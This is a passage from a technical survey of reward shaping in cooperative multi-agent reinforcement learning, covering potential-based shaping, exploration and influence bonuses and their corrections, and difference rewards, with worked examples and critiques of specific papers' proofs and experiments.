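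A mismatch in the discount factors has a less obvious effect. If the shaping uses g in place of the learner's γ, each intermediate state s_t adds (g − γ)Φ(s_t) to the return, discounted like the reward for the transition into s_t. When g is larger than γ, this rewards the learner at every step for being in a state with a high potential.

Suppose an agent is one step from the goal, in a state with a potential of 12. Its teammate is ready, and the team earns 10 as soon as the agent takes the last step. The learner's discount factor is 0.95 and the weight is 1.

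| | Team reward alone | Shaping discount 0.95 | Shaping discount 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finish now** | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| **Wait one step, then finish** | 9.5 | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| **Never finish** | 0 | −12 | 0 |

With matching discounts, every entry is exactly 12 below the team reward alone, and finishing at once is best. With a shaping discount of 1, waiting a step is better than finishing at once, and never finishing is better still. By waiting a step, the agent loses 5% of the team reward and gains 5% of the potential, so waiting becomes better once the potential exceeds 10. At a potential of 8, the agent would still finish at once, but the advantage of doing so over waiting a step would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A small mismatch can therefore be harmless when the potentials are small.

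Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, knowingly used a shaping discount that differed from the learner's. They simulated a factory with a 5 × 5 grid of machines, where up to eight agents each carry an item to the machines it needs. Their potential rises by 1 for each finished task and falls with every step, collision or wrongly used machine. In most of their experiments the shaping discount was 1 and the learner's was 0.95. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires equal values, but judge the practical impact negligible in their case, and add that the neural-network learners they used have no optimality guarantee anyway.

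Their evidence is a separate experiment in which both discounts were 1 and episodes ended in a state with a potential of zero. But that experiment also had six agents and an emergency signal at which they had to freeze, while the other experiments had four or eight agents and no such signal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the discount. Neural networks may also fail to find an optimal policy, but that is no reason to change which policy is optimal.

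A bigger difficulty in applying the theorem to this work is that Ritz and colleagues left out the original reward and trained the agents only on differences in potential. If both conditions of the theorem hold, these rewards add up to the same total for every policy, so the agents have nothing to optimise. In most of the experiments the conditions did not hold, and the differences acted as ordinary rewards, such as 1 for a task and −0.1 for a step. In the experiment with matching discounts, the set-up as described gives all policies equal returns, so the theorem can't explain what the agents learned.

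*SAT-MARL* shows that the timing of penalties matters. With eight agents, applying all the penalties from the start reduced violations but slowed the work. Independent learners that got the penalties gradually ended with nearly as few violations and finished much faster. In the emergency experiment, agents given every penalty from the start failed to complete their tasks within the 50-step limit, while agents that got them gradually succeeded.

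### Bad equilibria survive too

Potential-based shaping keeps the bad equilibria, like any reward that ranks every unilateral change as T does. In a game with a single decision, for example, every combination of actions starts from the same state and ends the episode, so all combinations earn agent i the same extra amount, −λΦ_i(s_0). Both agents Waiting therefore remains an equilibrium of the Go/Wait game whatever the potential. A potential that is zero at the end cannot reproduce the bonus for running that removed the worse equilibrium in the passing example, because that bonus must differ between two actions taken in the same state.

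In longer tasks, a potential can still influence which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko explain how this happens in Q-learning, where each agent keeps a table Q(s, a) of the return it expects from taking action a in state s. After each move, the agent shifts the entry for that state and action a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Devlin and Kudenko compare an agent that receives the shaping reward with one that receives no shaping reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both agents have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step.

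The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most exploration rules, such as usually taking the best-looking action and sometimes a random one, depend only on the differences between actions. Under such rules the two agents choose actions with identical probabilities. A fixed potential is thus equivalent to a set of initial guesses about how good each state is. (A potential that changes during training is not, because the starting table can't contain later changes. It can go on influencing exploration for as long as training lasts.)

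The initial guesses eventually stop mattering for a single agent that tries every action often enough. In a team they may keep mattering, because each agent's early behaviour determines what its teammates learn to expect. Suppose two robots can meet at a near depot for a team reward of 4 or at a far depot for 10, and earn nothing if they go to different places. Both meetings are equilibria. A potential that rises towards the far depot makes the robots more likely to meet there early on, after which neither has a reason to change. The theorem also covers a potential that rises towards the near depot, which can leave them with 4 just as reliably.

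Devlin and Kudenko confirmed in experiments that potential-based shaping can change the joint policy the agents settle on. They also cite two earlier applications where it made a better equilibrium more likely. Both results depend on how good the guess behind the potential is.

Lu and colleagues recommend a potential as close as possible to V_i*, the return that player i expects from each state when everyone follows an equilibrium. With Φ_i = V_i*, the value of any joint action equals its immediate shaped reward, so a player only needs to look one step ahead. But computing V_i* requires solving the game, so in practice a designer has to approximate it. If the game has several equilibria, each has a different V_i*, and the designer also has to know which one to aim for.

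### Potentials supplied by language and vision models

Two methods published in 2025 take the guess from a large pretrained model. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains all eleven players of a team in Google Research Football, with a team reward only for goals. The system draws each state as a picture of the pitch and passes it to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. The potential is CLIP's score for the picture and a sentence such as "The ball is close to the opponent's goal." Every 50 rounds of training, a larger model takes a replay and recent results as input and picks the next sentence from a prepared list.

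Ma and colleagues set the potential to zero at the end of each episode and used the learner's own discount factor, so their design meets both conditions. It beat a strong scripted opponent clearly more often than the comparison methods did. One of those methods also had a potential-based reward, computed from 2018 World Cup data as the chance that possession at each point on the pitch leads to a goal. It stopped improving after about 15 million steps, as did two methods without shaping. Those methods had learned strategies in which one player dribbled towards the goal while the others ran to the edge of the pitch. The theorem applies to both potentials, so it doesn't show in advance which would help.

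The weight also affected the win rate, although in theory it shouldn't change the equilibria. Ma and colleagues tried weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 and got the best win rate at 0.5. The win rate was low at a weight of 1, which they attribute to the frequent shaping rewards outweighing the rare reward for a goal. If the implementation matches the theory, the incentives were the same at all three weights, and the win rates differed because of what the agents managed to learn in about 28 million steps. When the researchers kept a single sentence throughout, the team's style followed it. For example, a sentence about attacking led to more shots, and one about dribbling led to more completed passes.

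Their stated aim was football that fits human common sense. Shaping that is exactly potential-based can steer learning towards such play, but it can't give that play a higher return than a strategy that defies common sense and scores equally often.

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi et al., 2025) instead uses a language model to compare pairs of states from one agent's point of view, and trains a scoring function σ_i to agree with its answers. Agent i's reward is the change in its score, σ_i(o′) − σ_i(o), where o and o′ are its encoded observations before and after the move. Using the change limits the damage from unreliable answers, because if the language model's answers about two states are inconsistent, their scores end up close together and the reward is near zero.

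In tasks where agents must adapt to each other's behaviour, the language model's prompt includes the assumption that the teammate will take the best action for the team. This pushes the scores towards a good equilibrium and away from arrangements in which one agent does the work of an idle teammate.

The reward resembles potential-based shaping, but it omits the discount factor and is set to zero whenever the agent stays still. Lin and colleagues do not prove that it preserves equilibria. The second change can let agents gain reward by repeating a cycle of moves, which potentials were meant to prevent. Suppose a teammate's move lowers an agent's score from 5 to 3 while the agent stands still. The agent loses nothing, and if it then moves and brings the score back to 5, it earns 2. The pair could repeat this indefinitely.

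The experiments show no sign of such a loop. In one task, two agents had to press separate switches to open a door. Agents trained with GPT-4o's rankings reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, faster than those trained on the team reward or on simple hand-written bonuses. Rewards from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed in the same task. Repeating each question helped, and with simulated rankings that were right 80% of the time, four answers per pair were enough to reach the best return. Each result comes from three training runs in small environments, so the experiments could easily have missed a rare exploit.

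### Keeping the order of trajectories

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, May 2026) drops the potential and replaces the original reward altogether. It calls two rewards total-order equivalent if they rank every pair of trajectories (full sequences of states and actions in an episode) the same way. *ARMS* proves that if an agent's new reward is equivalent to its old one given its teammates' policies, the agent has the same best responses under both. If this holds for every agent and all policies of its teammates, the games with the old and new rewards have the same Nash equilibria.

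The proof assumes that the environment and the teammates' policies are deterministic. It needs these assumptions because a new reward can keep trajectories in the same order but change the size of the differences between their returns, which can change which action is best on average. Suppose an agent can choose a trajectory worth 4 for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 10. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so the agent should take it. A new reward that makes the three trajectories worth 0, 6 and 10 keeps their order, but now the certain outcome is worth 6 and the gamble is still worth 5. A teammate that picks its actions at random creates the same kind of gamble. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it shifts all returns by the same amount, which keeps their averages in the same order.

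In training, *ARMS* only approximates the equivalence. It alternates between training the policies on a learned reward and adjusting that reward to rank short pieces of trajectory as the original reward does. The learned reward is a neural network that all the agents share, and it takes only one agent's observation and action as input at a time. The pieces are 16 steps long, but in most experiments the original reward arrived only every 20 steps, so some pieces contained no reward to rank them by. The theorem therefore motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that the trained system keeps the equilibria.

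Abboud and Gal tested *ARMS* on groups of 8, 16 and 32 agents that had to reach a series of goals on a crowded grid without blocking each other. The original reward, paid out in batches, was 0.01 for each waypoint an agent entered on its planned path. With 16 agents and a delay of 20 steps, agents trained independently with *ARMS* collected a total of 2,156, compared with 1,307 for potential-based shaping by distance to the goal and 1,213 for no shaping. At a delay of 30 steps, the totals were 1,800, 905 and 763. When the original reward arrived at every step, *ARMS* had no advantage.

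But the agents with the high totals rarely reached their goals. At the exploration setting used for those results, the 16 agents together reached about one goal every two 256-step episodes. Abboud and Gal explain that agents can collect the waypoint reward by moving back and forth, and that with too little exploration, the policy and the learned reward reinforce each other in this behaviour. The original reward already had this flaw, and a method that preserves its ranking of trajectories will preserve a ranking that favours moving back and forth.

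With much more exploration, the same 16 agents reached about eight goals per episode, and 32 agents reached about thirty, or roughly one each. Abboud and Gal give these goal counts only for *ARMS*, so we can't tell whether it completes more of the task than the alternatives. On 50 new maps, 32 agents trained with *ARMS* had 4.3 collisions per time step, compared with 6.6 for potential-based shaping and 7.8 for no shaping. This could mean they coordinated better, but agents also collide less when they move back and forth in one place.

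## Exploration and influence rewards

Potential-based shaping is safe because the discounted total of the added rewards is the same for every joint policy. With exploration bonuses and influence rewards, an agent can normally increase that total by changing its behaviour, so these rewards can rule out the team optimum. Several methods try to keep the benefits of these rewards without changing what the agents finally learn to do.

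### How the bonuses are computed

The simplest novelty bonus counts visits. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, tested the bonus

F = α/n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s during the episode and α sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns α, the second α/2 and the third α/3.

Counting only works if the same states recur, so methods for larger tasks use prediction errors. In random network distillation (RND), a fixed network with random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the prediction error, which shrinks as the agent revisits a state.

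*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes an influence reward with a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and the joint action. The model first predicts the few steps that follow the action agent i took. It then repeats this with 64 alternative actions for agent i, keeping the starting state and the teammates' first actions the same. After the first step, all agents follow their current policies. The influence score c_i is the average distance between the teammates' predicted states (their positions or health, for example) after the real action and after the alternatives.

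Looking several steps ahead can reveal delayed effects. Suppose agent i steps out of a corridor that a teammate will reach two steps later. One step ahead, the teammate is in the same place whether or not agent i moved, so the score is zero. Three steps ahead, the teammate is through the corridor if agent i moved and stuck behind agent i if it didn't.

Exploration and influence rewards are usually not differences in potential, because their total depends on the policy. An agent that takes a detour through 20 new cells collects more count bonuses than one that walks through 10 and finishes. An agent that keeps stepping in and out of the corridor can collect influence rewards throughout the episode.

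Forbes and colleagues work out when the count bonus makes delay worthwhile. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal worth 1, in a cell it has visited n times. By waiting one step, it loses 1 − γ and gains α/(n + 1). With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the agent loses 0.005 and gains 0.01 in a cell it has just entered for the first time, so the bonus changes the optimal policy. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025.

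### Bonuses that depend only on the state

Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, claim that a bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it depends only on the state. Their own bonus rewards an agent for being in states that resemble those in recordings of an expert.

The proof in their appendix applies to any task and any bonus that is a function of the state. They correctly split the value of a policy into the expected return from the original reward and the expected total of the bonus, and they acknowledge that this total depends on which states the policy visits. But they then conclude that the total can't affect the ranking of policies, because the bonus doesn't depend on actions. This step is wrong, since an agent's actions determine which states it visits.

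Suppose an agent stands between a goal and a side room. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The side room earns nothing from the task, but the agent receives a bonus of 0.1 for every step it spends there. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the bonus changes the agent's best choice from going to the goal to staying in the room. Staying loses L = 1 in task reward and gains G = 10 in bonus, so it is the better choice whenever the weight on the bonus is above L/G = 0.1.

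The claim would be true if every policy collected the same discounted total bonus, as with a constant bonus in episodes of fixed length. The theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which Malomgré and Simoens cite, covers differences in potential, not every function of the state.

Their appendix contains a counterexample, which they present as a pitfall. Six states lie in a row. The agent receives a bonus of 1 in each of the first three states and in the last, where it also earns 10 from the task and the episode ends. They warn that an agent could get stuck moving back and forth among the early states, but with γ = 0.99 this behaviour is optimal under the combined reward, since it earns 100 and walking straight to the end earns about 13.4.

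In the main text, Malomgré and Simoens add the condition that the bonus decays to zero. The final objective is then the original one, but the agent has spent part of its training on a different objective.

### Bonuses that fade

Once the weight of a bonus reaches zero, the agents train on T alone and every team optimum is an equilibrium again. But they start with the policies they learned under the bonus. In the passing example, a bonus of more than 20 for staying makes the outcome worth 4 the only equilibrium. If the designer then fades the bonus to zero, the players start from that equilibrium and can leave it only by changing their policies together. In single-agent learning, an agent that keeps exploring can find a better policy by itself.

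A bonus can also fade too early. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES) lowers the bonus's weight in equal steps to zero, which restores the original objective. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards, using an RND bonus whose weight reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered.

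How fast the bonus should decay depends on how misleading it is. Malomgré and Simoens multiplied its weight by a number between 0.999995 and 0.999999 at each training step, which halves the weight every 139,000 to 693,000 steps. They chose a fast decay for a simulated robot whose expert recordings were poor and a slow one for a robot with better recordings. They knew the quality of the recordings in advance, but designers often don't. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the relationship between how fast a reward changes and how stably the agent learns is unresolved.

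### Taking the bonus back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the method that gives the 2024 paper its title, pays the bonus as usual and takes back the total on the last step. For an episode of N steps, numbered from 0, the corrected bonus is

F′_t = F_t, on every step before the last

F′_(N−1) = −(F_0/γ^(N−1) + F_1/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

The divisions by γ compensate for discounting. A deduction at the end of the episode counts for less than a bonus at the start, so the deduction has to be larger to cancel the bonus. If γ is 0.9 and the agent earns bonuses of 1 and 2 on the first two steps of a three-step episode, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 at the start. The last step deducts 1/0.81 + 2/0.9, or about 3.46, which is also worth 2.8 at the start. The discounted total of the bonuses and the deduction is zero in every episode, so the agent gains nothing by collecting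 more bonuses.

The proof requires each bonus to depend only on what has happened so far. The amount still to be deducted from the agent's reward at any point is then fixed, so it doesn't affect which action is best from there. Count bonuses and RND meet this condition, but most "empowerment" rewards don't, because they depend partly on the actions the agent could take from a state.

Most novelty bonuses are positive, so the deduction near the end of an episode may initially lead an agent to learn that the states there are bad. A normalised version of PBIM reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus at each step.

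Generalised reward matching (GRM) can take back each bonus earlier:

F′_t = F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i) F_i, summed over steps i from 0 to t

Here m(t, i) is the fraction of step i's bonus that the system takes back at step t. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1, and the system can't take back a bonus before giving it. The condition on future actions also applies to the original bonus. A simple version takes each bonus back after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. If D = 0, the bonus disappears immediately, and if D is as long as the episode, GRM is the same as PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM and potential-based shaping produce the same set of rewards. GRM's advantage is that the designer can start from an existing bonus instead of inventing a potential.

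They used the count bonus above to test both methods in DoorKey, a grid task in which an agent has up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives the average steps per episode at the end of training, with each bonus normalised except in rows marked otherwise.

| | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
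| **Plain bonus, not normalised** | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| **PBIM** | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| **PBIM, not normalised** | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| **GRM, 10-step delay** | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| **GRM, 1-step delay** | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

The results for the plain bonus fit the calculation about waiting. Where waiting can't increase its return, the agent with the plain bonus finished almost as quickly as the agent without a bonus. At the two larger values of α, it took about 60 steps, while the GRM agents took fewer than 40. Without any bonus, the agent failed to learn the task at γ = 0.995, so removing the bonus would have been worse.

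PBIM has the same guarantee as GRM, but its agents still took about 51 steps and failed completely without normalisation. The guarantee concerns which policy is optimal, and these agents had only 10 million training steps to find it. The variation that Forbes and colleagues report is among 16 parallel copies of the task, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

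They also trained agents ten times with each method on a small grid beside a cliff, where the best route takes 13 steps and no bonus is needed. Agents without a bonus found this route after about 500 episodes. Agents with a plain RND bonus needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards and settled on a slower route. With a one-step delay, GRM agents consistently found the best route, whether or not the bonus was normalised.

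Neither correction worked well in Montezuma's Revenge. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, PBIM multiplies the earliest bonuses by more than 10¹⁹ when it takes them back. Agents given penalties this large learned to stand still and never scored. GRM did best with a one-step delay, but both the normalised version (p = 0.009) and the other version (p = 0.031) scored significantly below plain RND over ten runs each.

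### Correcting the bonus only where it changes a choice

PBIM and GRM cancel the total bonus even when it agrees with the task. For example, they would cancel a harmless bonus that simply repeats the task reward. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues proposed an alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which changes a bonus only if it would make a worse action look at least as good as the current policy, or a good action look worse.

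ADOPS uses one critic for the task reward and another for the bonus. V_E and V_I are the returns they expect from the current state under the current policy. Q_E is the expected task return if the agent first takes the action in question, F is the bonus for that action, and V_I(s′) is the expected bonus return from the next state. ADOPS calculates

Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

This is the amount by which the action's total value, task and bonus together, falls short of what the agent expects under its current policy. The correction added to F is

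min(0, Ω − ε) if Q_E < V_E

max(0, Ω) if Q_E ≥ V_E

where ε is a tiny positive number. If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, the correction lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, the correction raises the bonus until it is at least as good overall. In all other cases the bonus stays the same.

In the side-room example, suppose the agent is one step from the goal and its current policy is to go there, so V_E = 1. Entering the room for one step and coming back delays the goal by two steps, so Q_E = 0.99² ≈ 0.98. The bonus of 0.1 would raise the total to 1.08 and make the detour worthwhile. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.02, which leaves the total just under 1, so the agent still gets a small reward for exploring but no longer prefers the detour.

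The proof assumes that the critics are accurate. It also assumes that training never ends at a policy if, in some state, switching to another action would look at least as good as keeping the current one before the switch and strictly better after it. It doesn't require episodes to end or the bonus to be independent of future actions.

Forbes and colleagues trained each of three ADOPS variants 20 times in Montezuma's Revenge. All three scored higher on average than plain RND, but only one was significantly better (p = 0.038). That variant phased in the correction because the critics are less accurate early in training. One significant result among three variants is fairly weak evidence that ADOPS improves on RND. The advantage over PIES was much clearer, with p < 0.0001 for every variant.

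### What a team version would need

The proofs and experiments for PBIM, GRM and ADOPS all involve a single agent. Forbes and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the settings PBIM covers, but they base this on the principle that a new method inherits the earlier extensions it is compatible with.

PBIM and GRM extend to teams if the system takes back all of agent i's bonuses by the end of each episode, using the learner's discount factor, so that their total is zero whatever the agents do. Agent i's shaped return then equals the team return for every joint policy, so the shaped rewards and T have the same Nash equilibria, including the bad ones, as with potential-based shaping. For this to hold from the middle of an episode as well, agent i's bonus must not depend on any agent's future actions. An influence reward that credits an agent's earlier action based on what a teammate does next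 would break this condition.

ADOPS is harder to extend because V_E and Q_E depend on the teammates' policies, which keep changing. Each agent would need an accurate, up-to-date estimate of how the team return changes when it alone changes its action.

But a team version of ADOPS might restore a good equilibrium without restoring a bad one, which PBIM and GRM can't do. In the Go/Wait game at λ = 5, an agent receives −5 when both Go and could get 0 by Waiting instead. Waiting lowers the team reward by 10, so ADOPS would subtract slightly more than 5 from the reward for Waiting, and both Going would be an equilibrium again. When both Wait, an agent that switches to Go leaves the team reward at 0, so ADOPS wouldn't reduce the agent's bonus of 10, and the agent would still have a reason to Go. This calculation assumes perfect critics, and a general proof would have to account for all the agents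 learning at once.

### A separate policy for exploring

*Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds* (2024) gives each agent an exploration policy that learns from the bonus and a second policy that learns from the team reward alone. Only the second policy is needed after training. The bonus is therefore not part of the final objective, so every team optimum is an equilibrium for the final policies, however large the bonus is.

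The exploration policies still affect what the final policies learn, because they influence which actions the agents try. If the two attackers in the passing example rarely pass and run in the same attack, the final policies get little evidence that this combination is worth 10. Separate policies solve the incentive problem, but the agents can still miss the team optimum or settle at a worse equilibrium.

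### Paying for influence that helps the task

An agent can have a strong influence on its teammates by getting in their way. MAGIC therefore multiplies the influence score by a gate that depends on whether the team's last step went well. It measures this with the team advantage

A = T + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the expected team return, estimated by a critic that trains only on the team reward. MAGIC compares A with its recent average and converts the result into a gate κ between 0 and 1. Agent i's individual reward is then κc_i, with a weight λ as usual.

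The gate is a sigmoid, so it reduces the reward for harmful influence without removing it. An average step has a gate of 0.5, and a step one standard deviation below average still has a gate of about 0.27. All agents also share the same gate, so if one agent blocks a teammate while another does something very useful, the first still receives a large reward for its influence.

Yu and colleagues prove that a unique team optimum remains the best joint policy if

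Nλc_max/(1 − γ) < Δ

where N is the number of agents, c_max is the largest possible influence score and Δ is the gap in team return between the best and second-best joint policies. The left-hand side is the most that all the agents could ever collect in influence rewards. No single agent can gain by leaving the optimum under this condition either, since its own influence rewards are at most 1/N of that amount. But the limit is very strict. With five agents, γ = 0.99, a maximum score of 1 and a gap of 1, λ must be below 0.002. The proof uses only the fact that the gate never exceeds 1, so the same limit would apply with no gate at all.

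The evidence for the gate is therefore experimental. Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC on six combat scenarios based on the video game StarCraft, with five training runs each. It won 86.0% of games on average. SCIC, an earlier method that rewards influence one step ahead, won 78.1%, and MAPPO, the underlying learning algorithm without an influence reward, won 73.3%. On three of the scenarios, they also removed parts of the method:

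| | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| **Full method, three steps ahead** | 88.8% |
| **Without the gate** | 84.4% |
| **One step ahead, with the gate** | 82.5% |
| **No influence reward** | 75.6% |

Looking further ahead helped more than the gate did, and even ungated influence rewards were much better than none. This suggests that affecting teammates was usually useful in these scenarios. The gate mattered more in a predator–prey task, where removing it lowered the final return from 57.6 to 47.3.

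The influence scores also have to be accurate. When Yu and colleagues looked eight steps ahead, the average win rate on the three scenarios fell to 74.7%, and at ten steps it was 68.2%, both lower than with no influence reward. At ten steps, the model did no better than chance at separating actions with large effects from those with small ones. The gate can't correct inaccurate scores, because it depends on how well the team's step went, not on the accuracy of the score.

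### Exploring without lowering the team return

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, turn the team reward into a constraint. Their method, EFXplorer, looks for the joint policy that explores most, subject to

J_T(π) ≥ J_T(π̂)

where π̂ is a reference joint policy, such as the one from the previous round of training. The novelty reward comes from a network that estimates how far apart two states are in time. An agent's reward is the smallest estimated distance to its current state from any state it visited earlier in the episode, so it earns little by moving around in a familiar area.

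To solve this problem, EFXplorer gives each agent an exploration budget z_i, which is a target for its total novelty reward. It then tries to increase the smaller of two margins:

min{J_T(π) − J_T(π̂), J_ri(π) − z_i}

This "epigraph form" of the problem avoids adding the two rewards together, so there is no weight λ to tune. At each step, the algorithm compares the team advantage with the amount by which the agent's expected novelty reward exceeds its remaining budget, and trains the agent's policy on whichever reward has the smaller margin. To set new budgets, it considers recent episodes with a team return above a running reference level, picks the one with the most novelty, and moves the budgets partway towards that episode's novelty rewards.

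When a step harms the team but the agent is meeting its novelty target, the team margin is smaller, so the agent learns from the team reward. If the agent is far enough below its target, the novelty margin can be smaller, and the agent then learns from novelty instead. The relative size of the two rewards therefore still matters. Son and colleagues prove that the constraint holds if neither margin is negative at any state and action the agents encounter, but training only approximates this condition.

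In the reported experiments, EFXplorer outperformed strong baselines on three collections of simulated tasks, SMAX, VMAS and MPE. The constraint of preserving current performance can help or hinder a team, depending on the task. When both agents Wait in the Go/Wait game, either one can Go alone without lowering the team reward, so the constraint allows the exploration that leads to both Going. In the passing example, the constraint discourages either player from leaving the worse equilibrium without the other, so the team can improve only if both happen to change at the same time.

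## Rewards for each agent's own contribution

Exploration and influence rewards can conflict with the task because they measure something other than T. Another approach derives each agent's reward from T by estimating how much that agent contributed. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) ask which rewards will make the whole system perform well if every agent can learn to earn a high reward of its own. They warn of the tragedy of the commons, in which individual greed leaves the group worse off. Governments use laws to change people's incentives but have to work with the desires people already have, whereas the designer of a team of learning agents can choose the rewards from scratch.

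### Factored and learnable rewards

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, set two requirements. The first is that a reward should be factored. In a one-step game, agent i's reward r_i is factored if

r_i(a) ≥ r_i(a′) exactly when T(a) ≥ T(a′)

for all joint actions a and a′ that differ only in agent i's action. Rewards that agree with T in this way always keep the team optimum as an equilibrium.

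Wolpert and colleagues contrast this with a condition that sounds just as reasonable, which is that any change that raises every agent's reward should also raise T. Dividing T into shares always satisfies this condition, because T is the sum of the shares and rises if they all do. But an agent can still raise its own share while lowering the others' by more.

The second requirement is that a reward should be learnable, meaning that it depends mostly on the agent's own action:

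learnability = (sensitivity of r_i to agent i's action) / (sensitivity of r_i to the other agents' actions)

T is always factored, but in a large team it has low learnability, because each agent has only a small effect on it. A reward that depends only on the agent's own action has infinite learnability.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, note that in general a system can't be both factored and infinitely learnable for every agent. In the passing example, T is higher when B runs if A passes, but higher when B stays if A keeps the ball. A factored reward for B has to reverse its ranking in the same way, so it must depend on A's action, and B's learnability can't be infinite. A system can have both properties only if T ranks each agent's actions the same way whatever the others do.

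A reward can also be partly factored, and its degree of factoredness is the fraction of unilateral changes that r_i and T rank the same way. A factored reward has a degree of 1. With the bonus of 15 for running, B's shaped reward agrees with T when A passes and disagrees when A keeps the ball, so its degree is 0.5. That bonus still left the team optimum as the only equilibrium. Even a reward with a degree of 0.99 could prevent the optimum from being an equilibrium, because the remaining 1% might include a change away from the optimum. A designer who estimates the degree from samples therefore also needs to know which changes the two rewards rank differently.

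### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares the actual team reward with what the team would have earned if agent i had taken a default action c_i:

D_i(a) = T(a) − T(c_i, a_−i)

The subtracted term depends on the other agents' actions but not on agent i's. If agent i switches from a_i to a′_i, that term therefore cancels:

D_i(a_i, a_−i) − D_i(a′_i, a_−i) = T(a_i, a_−i) − T(a′_i, a_−i)

The agent gains or loses exactly as much as the team, so D_i is factored. D_i can replace T or be added to it at any weight.

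The proof works for any subtracted term that doesn't depend on agent i's action, so the designer can choose one that improves learnability. If T is a sum of separate contributions, subtracting what the team would have earned without agent i leaves only agent i's contribution. In the resource-gathering example, agent A no longer receives a reward for walking away while B collects something, because B would have collected it anyway.

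There are two classic forms:

- **Fixed default action.** Wolpert and Tumer call this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like without him. The default can be a real action, such as standing still, or the agent's absence.
- **Average action.** The aristocrat utility subtracts the average of T over all the actions agent i might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, this is the most learnable difference reward. But it requires an estimate of T for every alternative action.

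Suppose three robots each choose one of two sites to inspect. Site X is worth 10 to the team if at least one robot goes there, and site Y is worth 3. Robots 1 and 2 have chosen X. The table shows four possible rewards for robot 3, assuming it is equally likely to choose either site.

| Robot 3 chooses | T | Equal share of the site's value | Difference from absence | Difference from average action |
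|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Y** | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **X** | 10 | 3.33 | 0 | −1.5 |

Under both difference rewards, robot 3 earns 3 more at Y than at X, the same margin as under T. With equal shares, it earns slightly more by joining the other robots at X. Although the shares add up to T, no team optimum is an equilibrium under them, and the only equilibrium without randomisation is for all three robots to choose X.

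Difference rewards don't generally add up to T. When robot 3 chooses Y, T is 13, but robots 1 and 2 each receive nothing because the other would have covered X. Garrido-Merchán describes the Shapley value as the principled version of the same idea, partly because its credits add up to the team's return. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join. Computing it takes up to 2^(n−1) comparisons for each of n agents, whereas a difference reward takes one.

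When used as a reward, though, the Shapley value can rule out the team optimum. If all three robots choose X, the first to join adds 10 and the others add nothing, so each robot receives 3.33, its average contribution over all joining orders. Robot 3 would receive only 3 at Y, so it does better at X. Equal shares give the same rewards and the same result. Credits that add up to T can fairly describe who contributed what and still give agents bad incentives.

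### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem. Each week, 168 agents choose which of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and T is the sum over all seven nights. Since every agent has to go on some night, T is highest when six agents visit on each of six nights and the other 132 all visit on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing.

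The agents trained on one of three rewards: the team reward T, an equal share of the value of the night they attended, or a difference reward, which is the difference between T and what T would have been if the agent had stayed away. In a typical run, the average team reward after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with T and 3.25 with equal shares.

Equal shares fail because an agent's share, e^(−x/6), is always larger on a night with fewer visitors. An agent among the 132 earns almost nothing and could earn 0.31 by moving to a night with six visitors. The agents keep moving until about 24 visit each night, which is bad for everyone. With the difference reward, the same move earns the agent about −0.03, since a seventh visitor lowers that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the agent does better by staying on the crowded night.

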